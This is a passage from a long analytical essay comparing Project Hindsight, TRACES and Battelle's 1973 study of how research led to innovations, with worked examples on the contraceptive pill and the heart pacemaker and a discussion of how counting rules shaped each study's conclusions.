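The definitions affected the timing too. Research counted as mission-oriented only if it served a specific application concept, and nobody in 1900 had a concept of a video tape recorder. Early work could qualify only by serving some other application, such as the telegraph. The teams must have accepted some work of this kind, since they placed 22 percent of the mission-oriented events more than thirty years before the innovation. But the further back they looked, the less likely they were to find research that met the definition, even if the researchers had practical aims.

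Universities did most of the non-mission research, and companies did most of the development. TRACES also compared American and foreign contributions. Much of the early work was European, as it was for nylon. This supports Vannevar Bush's point that the United States had relied on Europe for basic science.

### The pill, from 1849 to 1960

The contraceptive pill combined results from separate lines of research. It contains a synthetic relative of progesterone, a hormone that the body makes in large amounts during pregnancy. Progesterone stops the ovaries from releasing more eggs, and the pill has the same effect in a woman who isn't pregnant.

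Before anyone could make the contraceptive pill, physiologists had to discover that a substance in the blood suppresses the release of eggs. Biochemists had to isolate that substance and identify it as progesterone. Organic chemists then had to make a cheap version that worked when swallowed, since progesterone itself has little effect by mouth. The table sorts fifteen steps from this history by the TRACES definitions. A full tracing would list many more.

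| Year | Step | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| 1849 | Arnold Berthold, in Göttingen, moves the testes of young cockerels to another part of the body. The birds still develop as normal males, so he concludes that the testes release something into the blood. | Non-mission |
| 1903 | Ludwig Fraenkel, in Breslau, shows that rabbits lose their pregnancies without the corpus luteum, a small body that forms in the ovary after it releases an egg. | Non-mission |
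| 1921 | Ludwig Haberlandt, in Innsbruck, makes rabbits temporarily infertile with ovaries transplanted from pregnant ones, and proposes a contraceptive for women. | Mission-oriented |
| 1929 | George Corner and Willard Allen, at the University of Rochester, maintain pregnancy in rabbits with an extract of the corpus luteum. | Non-mission |
| 1929 | Edward Doisy in St. Louis and Adolf Butenandt in Göttingen separately isolate estrone, one of the estrogens, the other main group of female sex hormones. | Disputed |
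| 1932 | Chemists settle the structure of the steroids, the family that includes cholesterol and the sex hormones. | Non-mission |
| 1934 | Four groups, including Butenandt's, isolate pure progesterone. | Disputed |
| 1937 | A. W. Makepeace and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania, stop rabbits from releasing eggs by injecting progesterone. | Non-mission |
| 1938 | Chemists at Schering, a Berlin drug company, find a change to the molecule that lets sex hormones work by mouth. | Mission-oriented |
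| 1940 | Russell Marker, at Pennsylvania State College, makes progesterone from a plant steroid. | Mission-oriented |
| 1944 | Maximilian Ehrenstein, at the University of Pennsylvania, removes one carbon atom from progesterone and finds that the result is still highly active. | Disputed |
| 1951 | Carl Djerassi's group at Syntex, a drug company in Mexico City that Marker had helped to found, combines the changes of 1938 and 1944 in a new hormone, norethisterone. | Mission-oriented |
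| 1951 to 1953 | Gregory Pincus and Min Chueh Chang, at the Worcester Foundation for Experimental Biology in Massachusetts, repeat the 1937 experiment and begin looking for a contraceptive. | Mission-oriented |
| 1954 to 1956 | John Rock, a Boston gynecologist, tests the new hormones on women, and the team runs a larger trial in Puerto Rico. | Development |
| 1957 to 1960 | The drug company G. D. Searle sells its pill for menstrual disorders and then wins approval to sell it as a contraceptive. | Development |

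The lines of research came together in the early 1950s, largely because of two women who were not scientists. Margaret Sanger, who led the American birth control movement, asked Pincus in 1951 whether he could develop a contraceptive pill. Katharine McCormick, a wealthy supporter of Sanger, paid for most of the work. By then the physiology had been in ordinary journals for fourteen years. Pincus and Chang tested many compounds from drug companies, and the most promising came from Syntex and Searle.

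Estrogen entered the pill by accident, as a small impurity in early batches of Searle's hormone. When the chemists removed it, more women had irregular bleeding, so the company put a measured amount back. The isolation of estrone in 1929 thus became relevant to the pill.

### Deciding what counts as non-mission

Five of the fifteen steps are fairly clearly non-mission research, and three are open to dispute. Butenandt isolated his hormones at a university and received a Nobel Prize for the research, but Schering supplied him with material and hoped to sell hormones as drugs. Ehrenstein's work was both a study of how a molecule's structure affects its activity and a step toward better drugs. Depending on how these three steps are classified, the non-mission share is between a third and just over half.

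Djerassi's work raises a different problem. His group wanted a hormone for menstrual disorders, and he later said that contraception had not been on their minds. The work is mission-oriented if any practical goal counts, but it could be classed as non-mission research if "a specific application concept" means the innovation under study, in this case the pill.

Zachary Pirtle and Jared Moore, who compared the two studies in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), thought the TRACES teams might have counted too many events as non-mission because, on a strict reading, research is mission-oriented only if it is for a specific application. A chemist trying to make better magnets in general might not qualify. They also noted that each team classified its events independently and that the report had no detailed rules for sorting them. Two teams could therefore have put similar work in different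 categories.

Evidence of researchers' motives is weaker the further back the work was done. The Hindsight teams could interview many of the engineers and scientists behind their events, although memories were often hazy. For older work, such as that of Berthold, who died in 1861, investigators have to infer motives from publications, and scientists writing for other scientists rarely discuss money or practical hopes. The TRACES investigators had much more of this older work to classify because their tracings went back so far.

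The choice of steps matters as much as their classification. The list above has ten steps from 1932 or later and only five from before. An investigator could easily add Friedrich Wöhler's work in the 1820s on making organic compounds, or the nineteenth-century research showing that living things consist of cells. Either addition would be correct, since the pill depends on that knowledge, and each would raise the non-mission share. The TRACES definition of a key event has no rule for where to stop, so the share depends partly on how much early science a team considers important enough to include.

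### Whether the inventors used the research

Research can look like a key event in an innovation's history without having played any part in it. In 1924 the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed that electrons behave as waves, and their very short wavelength explains why an electron microscope can show finer details than a light microscope. But Ruska recalled in his 1986 Nobel lecture that he and Knoll had not heard of de Broglie's theory when they began trying to focus electron beams. They drew on Hans Busch's 1926 calculation that a magnetic coil acts on electrons much as a glass lens acts on light.

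De Broglie's theory was still useful, because Ruska learned from it that the microscope could eventually far outperform one that used light. But a chart with a line leading from the theory to the invention would misrepresent how the invention came about. To avoid this mistake, a team has to show that the inventors knew of a piece of research, or learned its results from someone who did. Readers can check some of these links in the original papers, using the references in the second volume. Papers alone are often not enough, because engineers learn so much through personal contact, as the Hindsight teams found.

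### Who chose the innovations

The NSF and its contractor did not use a selection rule that would make the innovations representative of new technology in general. They chose five important successes, and the NSF, as sponsor, had an interest in the result. Pirtle and Moore thought the choices looked almost designed to show science leading in a straight line to innovation. They didn't claim that anyone chose the cases dishonestly, and there is no evidence that anyone did. An agency that funds science will naturally think first of technologies with well-known scientific roots.

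All five were also new kinds of product. Most technological work improves existing products, and improvements may draw on recent science much less often. The video tape recorder, for example, drew on magnetic theory and electronics from decades earlier, while the changes in its next model would have come mostly from engineering.

The tracings stopped at innovation, so they left out later improvements to the five products. Ampex and its competitors went on to add color to video recorders and make them smaller, and drug companies reduced the hormone doses in the pill. If most of that later work was mission-oriented research and development, as seems likely, the tracings understate the shares of mission-oriented research and of development. Stopping at innovation was still reasonable for a study of where innovations originate.

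Five cases is a small sample, and the cases were not fully independent. Ferrites and magnetic tape both depend on the theory of magnetism, so a single advance in that theory could count twice as evidence for the conclusion. In 1973 Battelle, another contract research organization, restudied the ferrites, the recorder and the pill for the NSF but left out the two research tools.

### The investigators' defense

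The investigators were more cautious about the economics than about the history. They conceded that people understood the relationship between non-mission research and the economy only in a general way. They compared this research to capital, in that society builds up a "fund of knowledge" and draws on it to produce innovations at a satisfactory rate.

The comparison helps explain the timing, because most deposits come long before the withdrawals, and it fits Bush's argument that companies won't pay for enough basic research. But using knowledge doesn't reduce it, as a withdrawal reduces a bank balance. The physiology that Pincus and Chang used remained just as available to everyone else. The need for new deposits therefore depends on whether innovators are running out of useful old knowledge, which the tracings could not show.

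The tracings also could not show how much research the country should fund. Like the Hindsight teams, the investigators counted only research that somebody had used, so the tracings do not show the return on an average grant. Non-mission research made up 70 percent of the events behind the innovations. If it made up 95 percent of all research over the same century, it was less productive per project than the other kinds, but if it made up only 40 percent, it was more productive. The NSF would have needed to know that share to turn the 70 percent figure into an argument for a larger budget.

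## Why the two studies reached opposite conclusions

Hindsight classed 0.3 percent of its events as undirected research, while TRACES classed about 70 percent of its events as non-mission research. Both studies worked backwards from finished technologies, but they started from different kinds of technology and had different rules about which research to accept, how to divide it into events and what to call it. Nearly all of these choices lowered Hindsight's figure or raised that of TRACES.

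| | Project Hindsight | TRACES | Effect on the share of research with no application in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-back period | To about 1945 for technology and 1935 for science | To the 1850s | Lowers Hindsight's share |
| Unit of counting | Any new idea, with the first work that tested it | Work that a team judged important to the innovation | Lowers Hindsight's share and raises that of TRACES |
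| Sorting | By content and by motive, with doubtful cases usually classed as directed | By motive, with doubtful cases often classed as non-mission | Lowers Hindsight's share and raises that of TRACES |
| Starting point | Weapons that improved on a predecessor | New civilian products and research tools | Lowers Hindsight's share and raises that of TRACES |
| Sponsor | A large buyer of technology | A funder of science | Probably the same, mostly through the choices above |

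### The look-back period

How far back the Hindsight teams traced a technology depended on the system's predecessor. If the predecessor used a cruder form of the technology, the team traced it back only to the time when the predecessor was in development. Otherwise, the team went back to about 1945. Isenson relaxed the rule for science and accepted some events from as early as 1935, which the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering openly called a double standard. Work on the BULLPUP missile began in 1954, so new technology had only nine years after the 1945 cutoff to reach it.

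Some scientists who wrote to *Science* in protest blamed Hindsight's result on this short period. To see how much a cutoff can matter, suppose that ten events led to a new device. Five were non-mission research, done 60, 45, 38, 30 and 25 years before the device's first use. Three were mission-oriented research, done 28, 18 and 12 years before, and two were development, done 8 and 3 years before.

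| Rule | Events accepted | Non-mission events | Non-mission share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year look-back | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 50-year look-back | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 50-year look-back, with the event at 25 years reclassified as mission-oriented | 9 | 3 | 33% |

Two teams could agree on every date in this history and still report shares of 0 and 50 percent. The last row shows the effect of a dispute like those over the chemistry of the pill. There are so few events that changing one judgment lowers the share by 11 points.

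The effect was smaller in the real TRACES data, where a 20-year look-back would have lowered the 70 percent figure to about 49 percent. It was therefore fair to criticize Hindsight for its short look-back, but most of the gap between the two studies must have had other causes.

### Whether a longer look-back would have changed Hindsight's result

In their 2019 comparison of the two studies, Pirtle and Moore defended the twenty-year period using Hindsight's charts of when the events had taken place. In system after system, events became scarcer further back than about five years before development began. They reasoned that if the cutoff had excluded a great deal of important research, the number of events should have risen toward the cutoff rather than fallen.

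The TRACES figures show why this inference is risky. If all the development work took place in the final decade before an innovation, then about 28 of every hundred key events fell in that decade, 15 in the decade before it, and 31 between twenty and thirty years before the innovation. Someone who stopped tracing at twenty years would have seen the count fall by almost half from one decade to the next and might have concluded that there was little left to find, even though more than half of the events lay further back.

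Hindsight's rules also help explain the decline. The teams traced an improved component back only as far as its predecessor, so fewer technologies could contribute events to the early years. Isenson noted too that coverage was better where the teams could easily reach the people who had done the work, and those people were presumably harder to find for a 1946 experiment than for a 1958 one.

Pirtle and Moore accepted that a fifty-year look-back from 1967 would probably have given basic science a significant role in several of the weapons, since it would have included some of the earliest advances in engines and aircraft design. But they expected that a repeat of Hindsight in 2014, looking back fifty years to the mid-1960s, would match what the original teams had found over twenty years. In their view, basic science contributes little to engineering-intensive systems once the first version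 exists, so reproducing the TRACES result would require looking back further and further.

They did not test this prediction. It's plausible for a transport aircraft, whose basic form has changed slowly since the C-141, but less plausible for equipment that relies on electronics. In 1988, research groups in France and Germany found that stacks of very thin magnetic layers change their electrical resistance sharply in a magnetic field. By 1997, IBM was selling disk drives that used the effect. A 2014 study of a military computer could have found this physics research well inside its look-back period, though one example can't establish what share of events such research would supply.

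Pirtle and Moore's argument is strongest when the investigators also compare the new device with a predecessor. Suppose an older version of the invented device came into use twenty years before the new one and already relied on all six of the earlier events. Hindsight's rule would exclude those six even with no time limit, leaving four events, none of them non-mission. A longer look-back alone would therefore have changed Hindsight's result much less than its critics supposed. But this follows from counting only what was new, and it doesn't show that the weapons could have been built without the older research.

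### What counted as one event

Isenson wanted to use the events to study management, so he needed each one to be small enough to fall under a single manager or budget policy. Defining events this way produces many of them wherever engineers solved many small problems, such as the fifty or so events behind MINUTEMAN II.

The TRACES teams kept only the work that they judged important. Development made up about a tenth of some 340 events, or roughly seven events per innovation. Engineers can hardly have brought a video tape recorder or an electron microscope to market with seven new ideas, so the teams must have left out most of the engineering or grouped it into larger units. Either practice raises the non-mission share. In the invented example, splitting the last development event into six separate improvements lowers the non-mission share over fifty years from 4 of 9 events (44 percent) to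 4 of 14 (29 percent).

Pirtle and Moore thought that Hindsight's definition might also leave out research with no engineering application of its own. The final report's wording is somewhat broader than the version they criticized, since it also covers ideas that researchers tested only scientifically. But the teams still looked only for ideas that had led to something new in a weapon.

The Hindsight teams also examined only a sample of events. They usually had about three months for each weapon, and by their own estimates they covered from 20 percent of the events for the C-141 to more than 95 percent for the naval mines. When a team couldn't investigate every event, it generally chose related events in one field rather than events from many fields. Isenson expected a complete count to show the same mix of science and technology.

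He may have been wrong, since old scientific work is often harder to trace, but a modest error would not have changed the result. If the 710 events that the teams documented were only a third of the true total, about 15 percent of the missing events would have to be undirected research to raise its overall share to 10 percent. Undirected research made up 0.3 percent of the events the teams did find.

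### Sorting by motive and sorting by content

The Hindsight teams sorted events by content as well as by motive. An event was science if it consisted of mathematics, theory or experiments about natural phenomena. Technology included developing a new material for some function and showing that an untried principle could do a particular job. Only science could count as undirected research, so the 91 percent of events classed as technology were excluded from that category.

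The TRACES teams sorted work by motive alone, so even a new material could count as non-mission research. Pirtle and Moore matched the two studies' categories and found that some of what Hindsight called technology could count as non-mission research under a loose reading of the TRACES definitions.

The two studies' definitions also put doubtful cases in opposite categories. Isenson classed the transistor work as directed because of the laboratory where physicists did it. Under the TRACES definitions, a physicist at a telephone company who studied crystals in the general hope of better electronics might qualify as non-mission. Isenson acknowledged that his definitions described only the two ends of a spectrum. Much industrial research lies between them.

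The way events were sorted could explain only part of the difference between the studies. If a TRACES team had classed all of Hindsight's science and all of its work on general-purpose parts and materials as non-mission, because it was not for one particular weapon, the non-mission share would be about 36 percent. This is a very generous reading, since someone developing a better rocket propellant clearly has an application in view. Even so, the share is lower than the 49 percent that the TRACES data give for the last twenty years.

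These calculations compare different technologies, so they are only a rough guide. But they suggest that the definitions, if interpreted loosely enough, could explain more of the gap than the look-back period could.

### Improved weapons and new products

The Hindsight teams chose weapons with comparable predecessors where they could, and they counted only the advances that the older weapon lacked. Isenson recognized that this affected the result. He doubted that his finding about the combined effect of many small advances would hold for the first atomic bomb, because the bomb seemed to him to have come from a few very significant events involving Einstein, Fermi and a handful of other physicists.

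Two of the twenty systems were nuclear warheads, but the team sampled only events that it thought typical of their non-nuclear components. The study therefore excluded the physics of fission, perhaps the clearest case of undirected research leading to a weapon. The first POLARIS, a missile launched from submarines, used surprisingly little new technology, according to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. Its designers worked to a tight schedule and based the launch tubes mainly on pre-1945 methods of firing torpedoes, which the team did not count either.

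The TRACES innovations also had predecessors, such as the light microscope for the electron microscope and film for the video recorder. But a light microscope has no electron beam or magnetic lens, so comparing it with the electron microscope would have removed hardly any of the key events. Hindsight's rule removes the most science when the new product closely resembles the old one, as MINUTEMAN II resembled MINUTEMAN I.

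In their 1967 article, Sherwin and Isenson suggested ways around this limit. Investigators could compare products further apart in time, such as military radios from 1916 and 1966, but this would be much harder because almost every part would differ and few records of the older radio's history might survive. They could also repeat the method in steps, comparing each weapon with its predecessor and that predecessor with the one before it, and add up the events.

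A good test would have been to count in steps, going from each weapon back to its predecessor until reaching one with no close predecessor, such as the first radar or the first long-range ballistic missile. If undirected research matters mainly at the start of a technology, its share of the contributions should be much higher for the earliest weapons than for later ones. The Hindsight teams did not do this.

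### The sponsors' interests

The Pentagon staffed the Hindsight teams with its own people. Isenson argued that outside contractors would know less about how the department managed research and would have more trouble getting information from companies that wanted to protect their work. This gave the teams good access, but it also left Defense Department employees judging whether Defense Department research had been worthwhile.

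The Defense Department had its own basic research budget to defend in Congress, so Hindsight's finding that undirected research contributed little was unwelcome. Readers have more reason to suspect bias in the finding that helped the department most, which was that it had paid for 85 percent of the useful events.

Other agencies had an interest in the wording. According to Greenberg, one section of the draft that worried the NSF and the White House science office opened with the conclusion that the contribution of recent undirected research was "very small." The Pentagon then published a version in which recent research in science contributed most when the effort was "oriented." Both statements fit the data, but the second doesn't show how little the teams had found that recent undirected research contributed.

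The NSF had its own stake in TRACES. Even without conscious bias, each sponsor asked a question that led to rules suiting its interests. The Pentagon wanted to know what its recent spending had bought, so it made sense to use a recent cutoff and compare new weapons with older ones. The NSF wanted to know where major innovations had come from, so it was reasonable to go back a century.

People from each study could test directly for further bias by classifying the other study's events without knowing the original classifications. Pirtle and Moore wrote in 2019 that scholars had still not rigorously compared the accuracy of the two studies.

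### Research that led nowhere

Isenson started with finished weapons because researchers often don't know where others use their results, so investigators who start with the research can easily miss the uses. Starting with a weapon also removed any doubt that a contribution had been useful. But the teams never examined a project that had failed, and the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering accepted the risk of significant "errors of omission." TRACES had the same limitation, since it covered five major successes.

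This omission is a serious problem for Isenson's suggestion that the science budget should be about a tenth of the technology budget. Multiplying the number of events of each kind by their median cost puts science at about 13 percent of the cost of technology, close to his figure.

These costs cover only successful projects. Suppose, for illustration, that one technology project in five produces something that a weapon uses, but only one science project in twenty does. To get the same results, the department would also have to pay for the failures, and science would then cost more than half as much as technology. If the two kinds of project succeed equally often, the figure stays at 13 percent. The teams didn't record success rates, so their data can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

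The median is also hard to use for budgeting, because a budget has to cover the total, and a few very expensive projects can raise the total a great deal without changing the median.

Failures are difficult to study because they leave fewer records. NCSES, the statistics agency within the NSF, worked with the research organization SRI on case studies of innovations that failed after companies brought them to market after 2000, using mainly press reports. NCSES noted that academic case studies of successful products are common, while failures get less coverage. Research that never led to a product is usually even harder to find than these failures, which had at least reached the market.

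Investigators can avoid much of this problem by starting with the research and following it forward. Project Retrosight, a four-year study by the policy research institute RAND Europe and Brunel University, did this for 29 grants for heart disease and stroke research awarded fifteen to twenty years earlier. According to RAND's *New Report Helps Inform Decisions about How Science Should Be Funded* (2011), clinical research had the greater impact on society over that period, and basic research had the greater academic impact.

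A study that starts with grants can include those that achieved little, but its results still depend on the period it covers. In TRACES, about 70 percent of the non-mission events took place more than twenty years before the innovation. If medical research is similar, many of the basic research grants had not yet had time to produce practical benefits when the RAND team examined them.

### What would have happened without the research

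A tracing shows that inventors used a piece of research, but not what would have happened if that research hadn't been done. Someone else might have made the same discovery a month later, or engineers might have managed without it.

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering touched on this question when it defended fundamental science. Besides the transistor, it cited radio and telephone communications, which it thought people could not have invented without the research of Hertz, Maxwell, Marconi and others. It also thought a search for new power sources would not have led to the atomic nucleus without the work of Curie and Fermi. These claims are reasonable, but they concern whole bodies of knowledge, while funding agencies mostly choose between individual projects.

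A research result can be indispensable even though the particular laboratory that produced it, or the agency that paid for it, made almost no difference. The contraceptive pill depended on someone isolating progesterone, and four groups did so in 1934. If any one of them had given up, the pill would probably have arrived at about the same time.

Sometimes the knowledge needed for an innovation is available but something else is missing. The physiology behind the contraceptive pill was published long before Pincus and Chang had Sanger's request and, above all, McCormick's money. A chart of research events would leave out both women, but without them the pill might have come years later.

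Engineers can also change their designs. Without a new way to weld aluminum, the designers of the M-102 howitzer might have accepted a heavier gun, joined the parts another way or waited. The Hindsight teams recorded what the designers used, but would have needed a separate investigation to learn what the designers would have done instead.

### Why a share of events is not a share of credit

Even if investigators knew what would have happened without each event, they would have trouble dividing the credit. The M-102 had about 40 percent more range than its predecessor, partly because of better steel in the barrel and partly because of work on propellants. Suppose, to simplify, that either advance alone would have added nothing. Removing either one would then lose the whole 40 percent. If each gets credit for what would be lost without it, the credits add up to 80 percent, twice the actual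 improvement.

One could divide the credit equally so that the shares add up to 100 percent. A percentage of events in effect does this, but equal division is only a convention, and the history of the gun doesn't show that the steel deserves half the credit.

Isenson wrote that the advances in an improved weapon tend to reinforce one another, which makes it hard to assign a part of the gain to each. The same advance often served several weapons, so its cost or value also had to be divided among them. The more complex the older weapon was, the more new knowledge engineers needed for a given improvement, so an event in a simple weapon and one in a complex weapon may not represent equal progress.

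The Defense Department had asked economists at the Institute for Defense Analyses and the RAND Corporation for an index comparing the cost of research with its value. They had made no significant progress by the time Isenson wrote his report, and he concluded that there was probably no simple relationship between the two. The department later dropped the work in favor of other studies, so the part of Harold Brown's request that concerned value for money went largely unanswered.

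### The value of the next dollar

Someone setting a budget needs to know what more money would achieve, which may be very different from what past money achieved on average. In a made-up example, two fields of research have each received $20 million. In one, the first $10 million produced eight useful results and the second only two, because the researchers had already solved the easier problems. In the other, each $10 million produced three.

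A tracing would find ten events from the first field and six from the second, so the first field's share would be 62 percent. An official who followed the shares would give it most of the new money. But if the pattern continued, another $10 million would produce at most two results in the first field and about three in the second.

Neither study collected the data needed to estimate the value of further spending, which would have required comparing results at different levels of funding. The Hindsight teams recorded what the median event cost, and the TRACES teams recorded when events happened and who was responsible.

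The Defense Department's spending on basic research more than doubled between 1958 and 1965, but Project Hindsight estimated that even directed research took about nine years to reach a weapon. Most of the research funded by the increase therefore could not yet have appeared in the weapons that Isenson's teams studied in the mid-1960s.

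## Battelle's 1973 study of decisive events

In 1973 Battelle's laboratories in Columbus, Ohio, finished a follow-up to TRACES for the NSF, called *Interactions of Science and Technology in the Innovative Process*. The investigators again traced successful innovations back to earlier research, but they also identified the events that had mattered most. Kostoff's review *Federal Research Impact Assessment* (1995) counts ten innovations in the study. Some, including ferrites, the video tape recorder and the contraceptive pill, came from TRACES, while others, such as the heart pacemaker, were new.

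### Significant and decisive events

Battelle's investigators collected significant events, which Kostoff describes as important activity in the history of an innovation, and classed some of them as decisive. A decisive event had to provide "a major and essential impetus to the innovation," so that without it the innovation would have been blocked or much delayed.

Each history therefore gave two counts, one of all the significant events and one of the decisive events among them. This partly answered the complaint that Hindsight had given a welding method and a step toward the transistor equal weight.

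The definition requires an event to be both essential and an impetus, and these requirements tend to favor different work. Much old science is essential, since nobody could have built a video recorder without the laws of electricity and magnetism. But it's hard to call those laws an impetus, because they gave nobody at Ampex a particular reason to start building one in the 1950s. Recent work by engineers often is an impetus, though other engineers might have managed without it. Requiring both therefore excludes much of the old science. Because TRACES had found that most non-mission research took place more than twenty years before the innovation, one would expect such research to make up a smaller share of decisive events than of significant ones.

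### The heart pacemaker

Special tissue in the heart produces an electrical signal that makes the heart muscle contract. In a condition called heart block, the signal fails to reach the main pumping chambers, which then beat too slowly or stop. A pacemaker replaces the signal with small, regular electric pulses.

The table applies the two requirements to ten steps in the history of the implanted pacemaker. The steps and verdicts are illustrative and are not Battelle's. "Essential" means a lasting implant depended on the knowledge or technique, and "impetus" means the step directly prompted or enabled the pacemaker work of the 1950s.

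| Year | Step | Kind of event | Essential | Impetus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1791 | Luigi Galvani, in Bologna, reports that electricity makes the muscles of dead frogs contract. | Non-mission | Yes | No |
| 1893 to 1907 | Wilhelm His, Sunao Tawara, Arthur Keith and Martin Flack find the tissue that starts the heartbeat and spreads it. | Non-mission | Yes | No |
| 1901 to 1903 | Willem Einthoven, in Leiden, records the heart's electrical signals accurately, which lets doctors recognize heart block. | Disputed | Yes | No |
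| 1940s | Samuel Ruben develops a compact, long-lasting mercury battery, which the Army uses in portable equipment. | Mission-oriented | Yes | Yes |
| 1947 | Physicists at Bell Telephone Laboratories invent the transistor. | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| 1952 | Paul Zoll, in Boston, keeps patients with heart block alive by sending pulses through the chest wall. | Mission-oriented | No | Yes |
| 1957 | Walton Lillehei's team, in Minneapolis, attaches a wire directly to the heart, which needs far less current. | Mission-oriented | Yes | Yes |
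| 1957 to 1958 | Earl Bakken, an engineer in Minneapolis, builds a pacemaker with transistors and a battery, small enough to wear. | Development | No | Yes |
| 1958 | Rune Elmqvist and Åke Senning, in Stockholm, implant a pacemaker in a patient. It fails within hours. | Development | No | No |
| 1960 | Wilson Greatbatch and William Chardack, in Buffalo, begin implanting a pacemaker with mercury batteries that can run for months. | Development | Yes | Yes |

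Four steps meet both requirements for a decisive event: the battery, the transistor, the wire to the heart and the Buffalo implant. The share of non-mission research depends heavily on which steps one counts.

| Steps counted | Number | Clearly non-mission | Non-mission if the disputed steps count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 20% | 40% |
| Essential | 7 | 29% | 57% |
| Essential and an impetus | 4 | 0% | 25% |

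Counting only the essential steps raises the share of nonmission research, because two of the three steps excluded are development and the other is mission-oriented. Counting only the essential steps that also provided an impetus removes all the physiology. Someone defending the NSF's budget would naturally prefer the first count, and someone defending a company's development laboratory would prefer the second, though both come from the same history.

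Several of these judgments are debatable. Lillehei's team was looking for a replacement for Zoll's method because its shocks through the chest were painful, so Zoll's work was arguably essential to theirs. Counting it would make five decisive steps and lower the maximum non-mission share to 20 percent. One could also argue that a surgeon could have paced a heart by trial and error, without knowing about the tissue that Keith and Flack had described.

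### What the test of decisiveness leaves open

Calling an event decisive is a claim about what would have happened without it. The claim may hold for the knowledge but not for any one laboratory, as with the four groups that isolated progesterone. The transistor was decisive for the pacemaker, because an implant needed something like it and vacuum tubes were too large and used too much power. But the Bell project may not have been decisive, because Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two German physicists working in Paris, built a similar device in 1948 without knowing about Bell's.

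The same is true of the implant itself. The groups in Stockholm and Buffalo worked on the idea separately, and a third group would probably have succeeded if both had given up. If "decisive" means that nobody else would soon have done the work, very few of the ten steps qualify. A funding agency choosing between projects would want this stricter test.

The test also works badly for technologies that improve through many small advances. About fifty events separated the MINUTEMAN II missile from its predecessor. If the engineers could have replaced any one of them or accepted a slightly worse missile, none was decisive, although together they produced the improvement. If removing any one would have made the missile useless, as in Isenson's argument about the guidance computer, all fifty were decisive. To choose between these answers, an investigator has to know what alternatives the engineers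 had, and the engineers had little reason to record the ones they never needed.

An investigator who knows the outcome may also overrate the approach that worked. Mercury batteries look essential to the pacemaker because the successful implants used them. Elmqvist chose a rechargeable battery instead, and someone might have made that design reliable with a few more years of work.

Events within each class still count equally. Among the pacemaker's decisive steps, the transistor counts as much as the wire to the heart.

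### What else the innovations needed

The investigators also examined what had influenced the decisive events and what the ten innovations had in common. Kostoff lists these findings:

- A technical entrepreneur, a person who pushed the project forward, was a major driving force.
- Somebody recognized the need early.
- Money was available. Battelle stressed government funding, but Kostoff broadened this to support from any source.
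- Separate fields of technology came together without anyone having planned it, although in some cases people had planned it.
- Most of the innovations originated outside the organization that developed them.
- Every innovation required additional inventions during development before customers would accept it.

Battelle had firsthand experience of most of this. Chester Carlson, who worked in a company's patent department, made the first dry photocopy in 1938, and many companies turned his process down. Battelle agreed to develop it in 1944. Its staff replaced the sulfur on Carlson's plates with selenium, which is much more sensitive to light. Haloid, a small maker of photographic paper, then took a license and turned the process into the Xerox office copier. The idea came from outside both organizations, Carlson promoted it for years, and it would have had little practical use without the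 later inventions.

The pacemaker is an especially good example of fields coming together without anyone planning it. Bell's physicists worked for a telephone company, Ruben's battery went into military equipment, and Lillehei's surgeons needed a pacemaker because heart operations sometimes caused heart block. A planner in 1945 who wanted to help patients with heart block would have had no obvious reason to fund semiconductor research.

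That favors supporting research in many fields, but it doesn't show how much of it should be undirected. The transistor and the battery both came from organizations with practical aims, and the people who later used them in pacemakers had different aims. A funder could get the same mixing of fields from many directed programs, provided their results were open to outsiders.

Chance may also have played a smaller part than the word "unplanned" suggests. Kelly, Kranzberg and colleagues (1975), in *Technological Innovation*, reviewed the literature on innovation and argued that accidental discoveries nearly always came to people who were already searching and knew the problem well enough to recognize the answer. Greatbatch, for example, reportedly discovered his circuit when he put the wrong resistor into a device for recording heart sounds, and he recognized the regular pulses as those of a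 heartbeat because he had been discussing heart block with doctors for years.

### Entrepreneurs or the stock of knowledge

Kostoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, disagreed with the weight Battelle gave to the entrepreneur. He accepted that the entrepreneurs had made the innovations happen sooner. But he saw in Battelle's charts that people in many fields had to build up an advanced pool of knowledge before anyone could combine it into an innovation. Once the pool existed, many people could have used it. He concluded that the timing of innovations depended on the growth of the pool rather than on any particular entrepreneur.

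The pacemaker's early history supports him. In 1932 Albert Hyman, a New York doctor, described a machine that sent pulses to the heart through a needle, powered by a hand-cranked generator. He knew the need, promoted the idea and used the term "artificial pacemaker," but few doctors adopted it. Without transistors, small batteries or open-heart surgery, he could not make a device that a patient could live with.

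The pill is a more ambiguous case. The physiology was understood long before Sanger approached Pincus, but an entrepreneur in 1940 would probably have failed, because a hormone that worked well by mouth became available only in 1951. Even after that, somebody had to see that the new hormone could be used as a contraceptive.

Battelle's method can't easily settle the question, because tracing a finished innovation always shows that the knowledge came first. The tracing would look the same whether an entrepreneur used the knowledge at once or decades later. Investigators would have to look for cases where the knowledge was complete and nobody used it, and they can't find those by starting from successful products. Kostoff himself thought the general conclusions of such studies were suspect because the studies were selective and anecdotal.

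The argument resembles an older one, which Kelly and colleagues illustrated with James Watt, between historians who credit individual inventors and those who credit social conditions. One side holds that eighteenth-century Britain was ready for the steam engine and somebody else would have invented it, while the other holds that the engine took the form it did because of Watt. Kelly and colleagues also pointed out that Watt lacked capital and business sense, which his partner Matthew Boulton supplied. They thought no single cause could explain innovation, and that in a modern company several people or departments may share the entrepreneur's work.

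### More cases of the same kind

Kelly and colleagues wrote that Battelle's study went over almost the same ground as TRACES, with more cases, and that further studies of successful inventions often add little to what is already known. But they thought the cases strengthened the argument for the importance of basic science. The NSF had also paid for their review, which makes the criticism more credible.

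Their complaint about successes applies to Battelle's list of factors. If every successful project in a sample had a determined champion, a manager learns little from that unless failed projects lacked one, and many inventions that nobody wanted had determined champions. Early recognition of a need has the weakness that Mowery and Rosenberg identified in Hindsight's findings.

Agreement between studies doesn't remove this weakness, because studies that start from successes could easily share the same error. In 1965 Arthur D. Little, also starting from successes, had traced weapons to a clearly understood need, relevant knowledge, and enough people and money to finish the job. These look much like Battelle's factors. Project Sappho (1971), a British study that Kelly and colleagues praised for including failures, compared successful innovations with similar ones that had failed. It found that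 the successful companies had understood their users' needs much better. Because of this comparison, Sappho provides stronger evidence about need than Battelle's study does.

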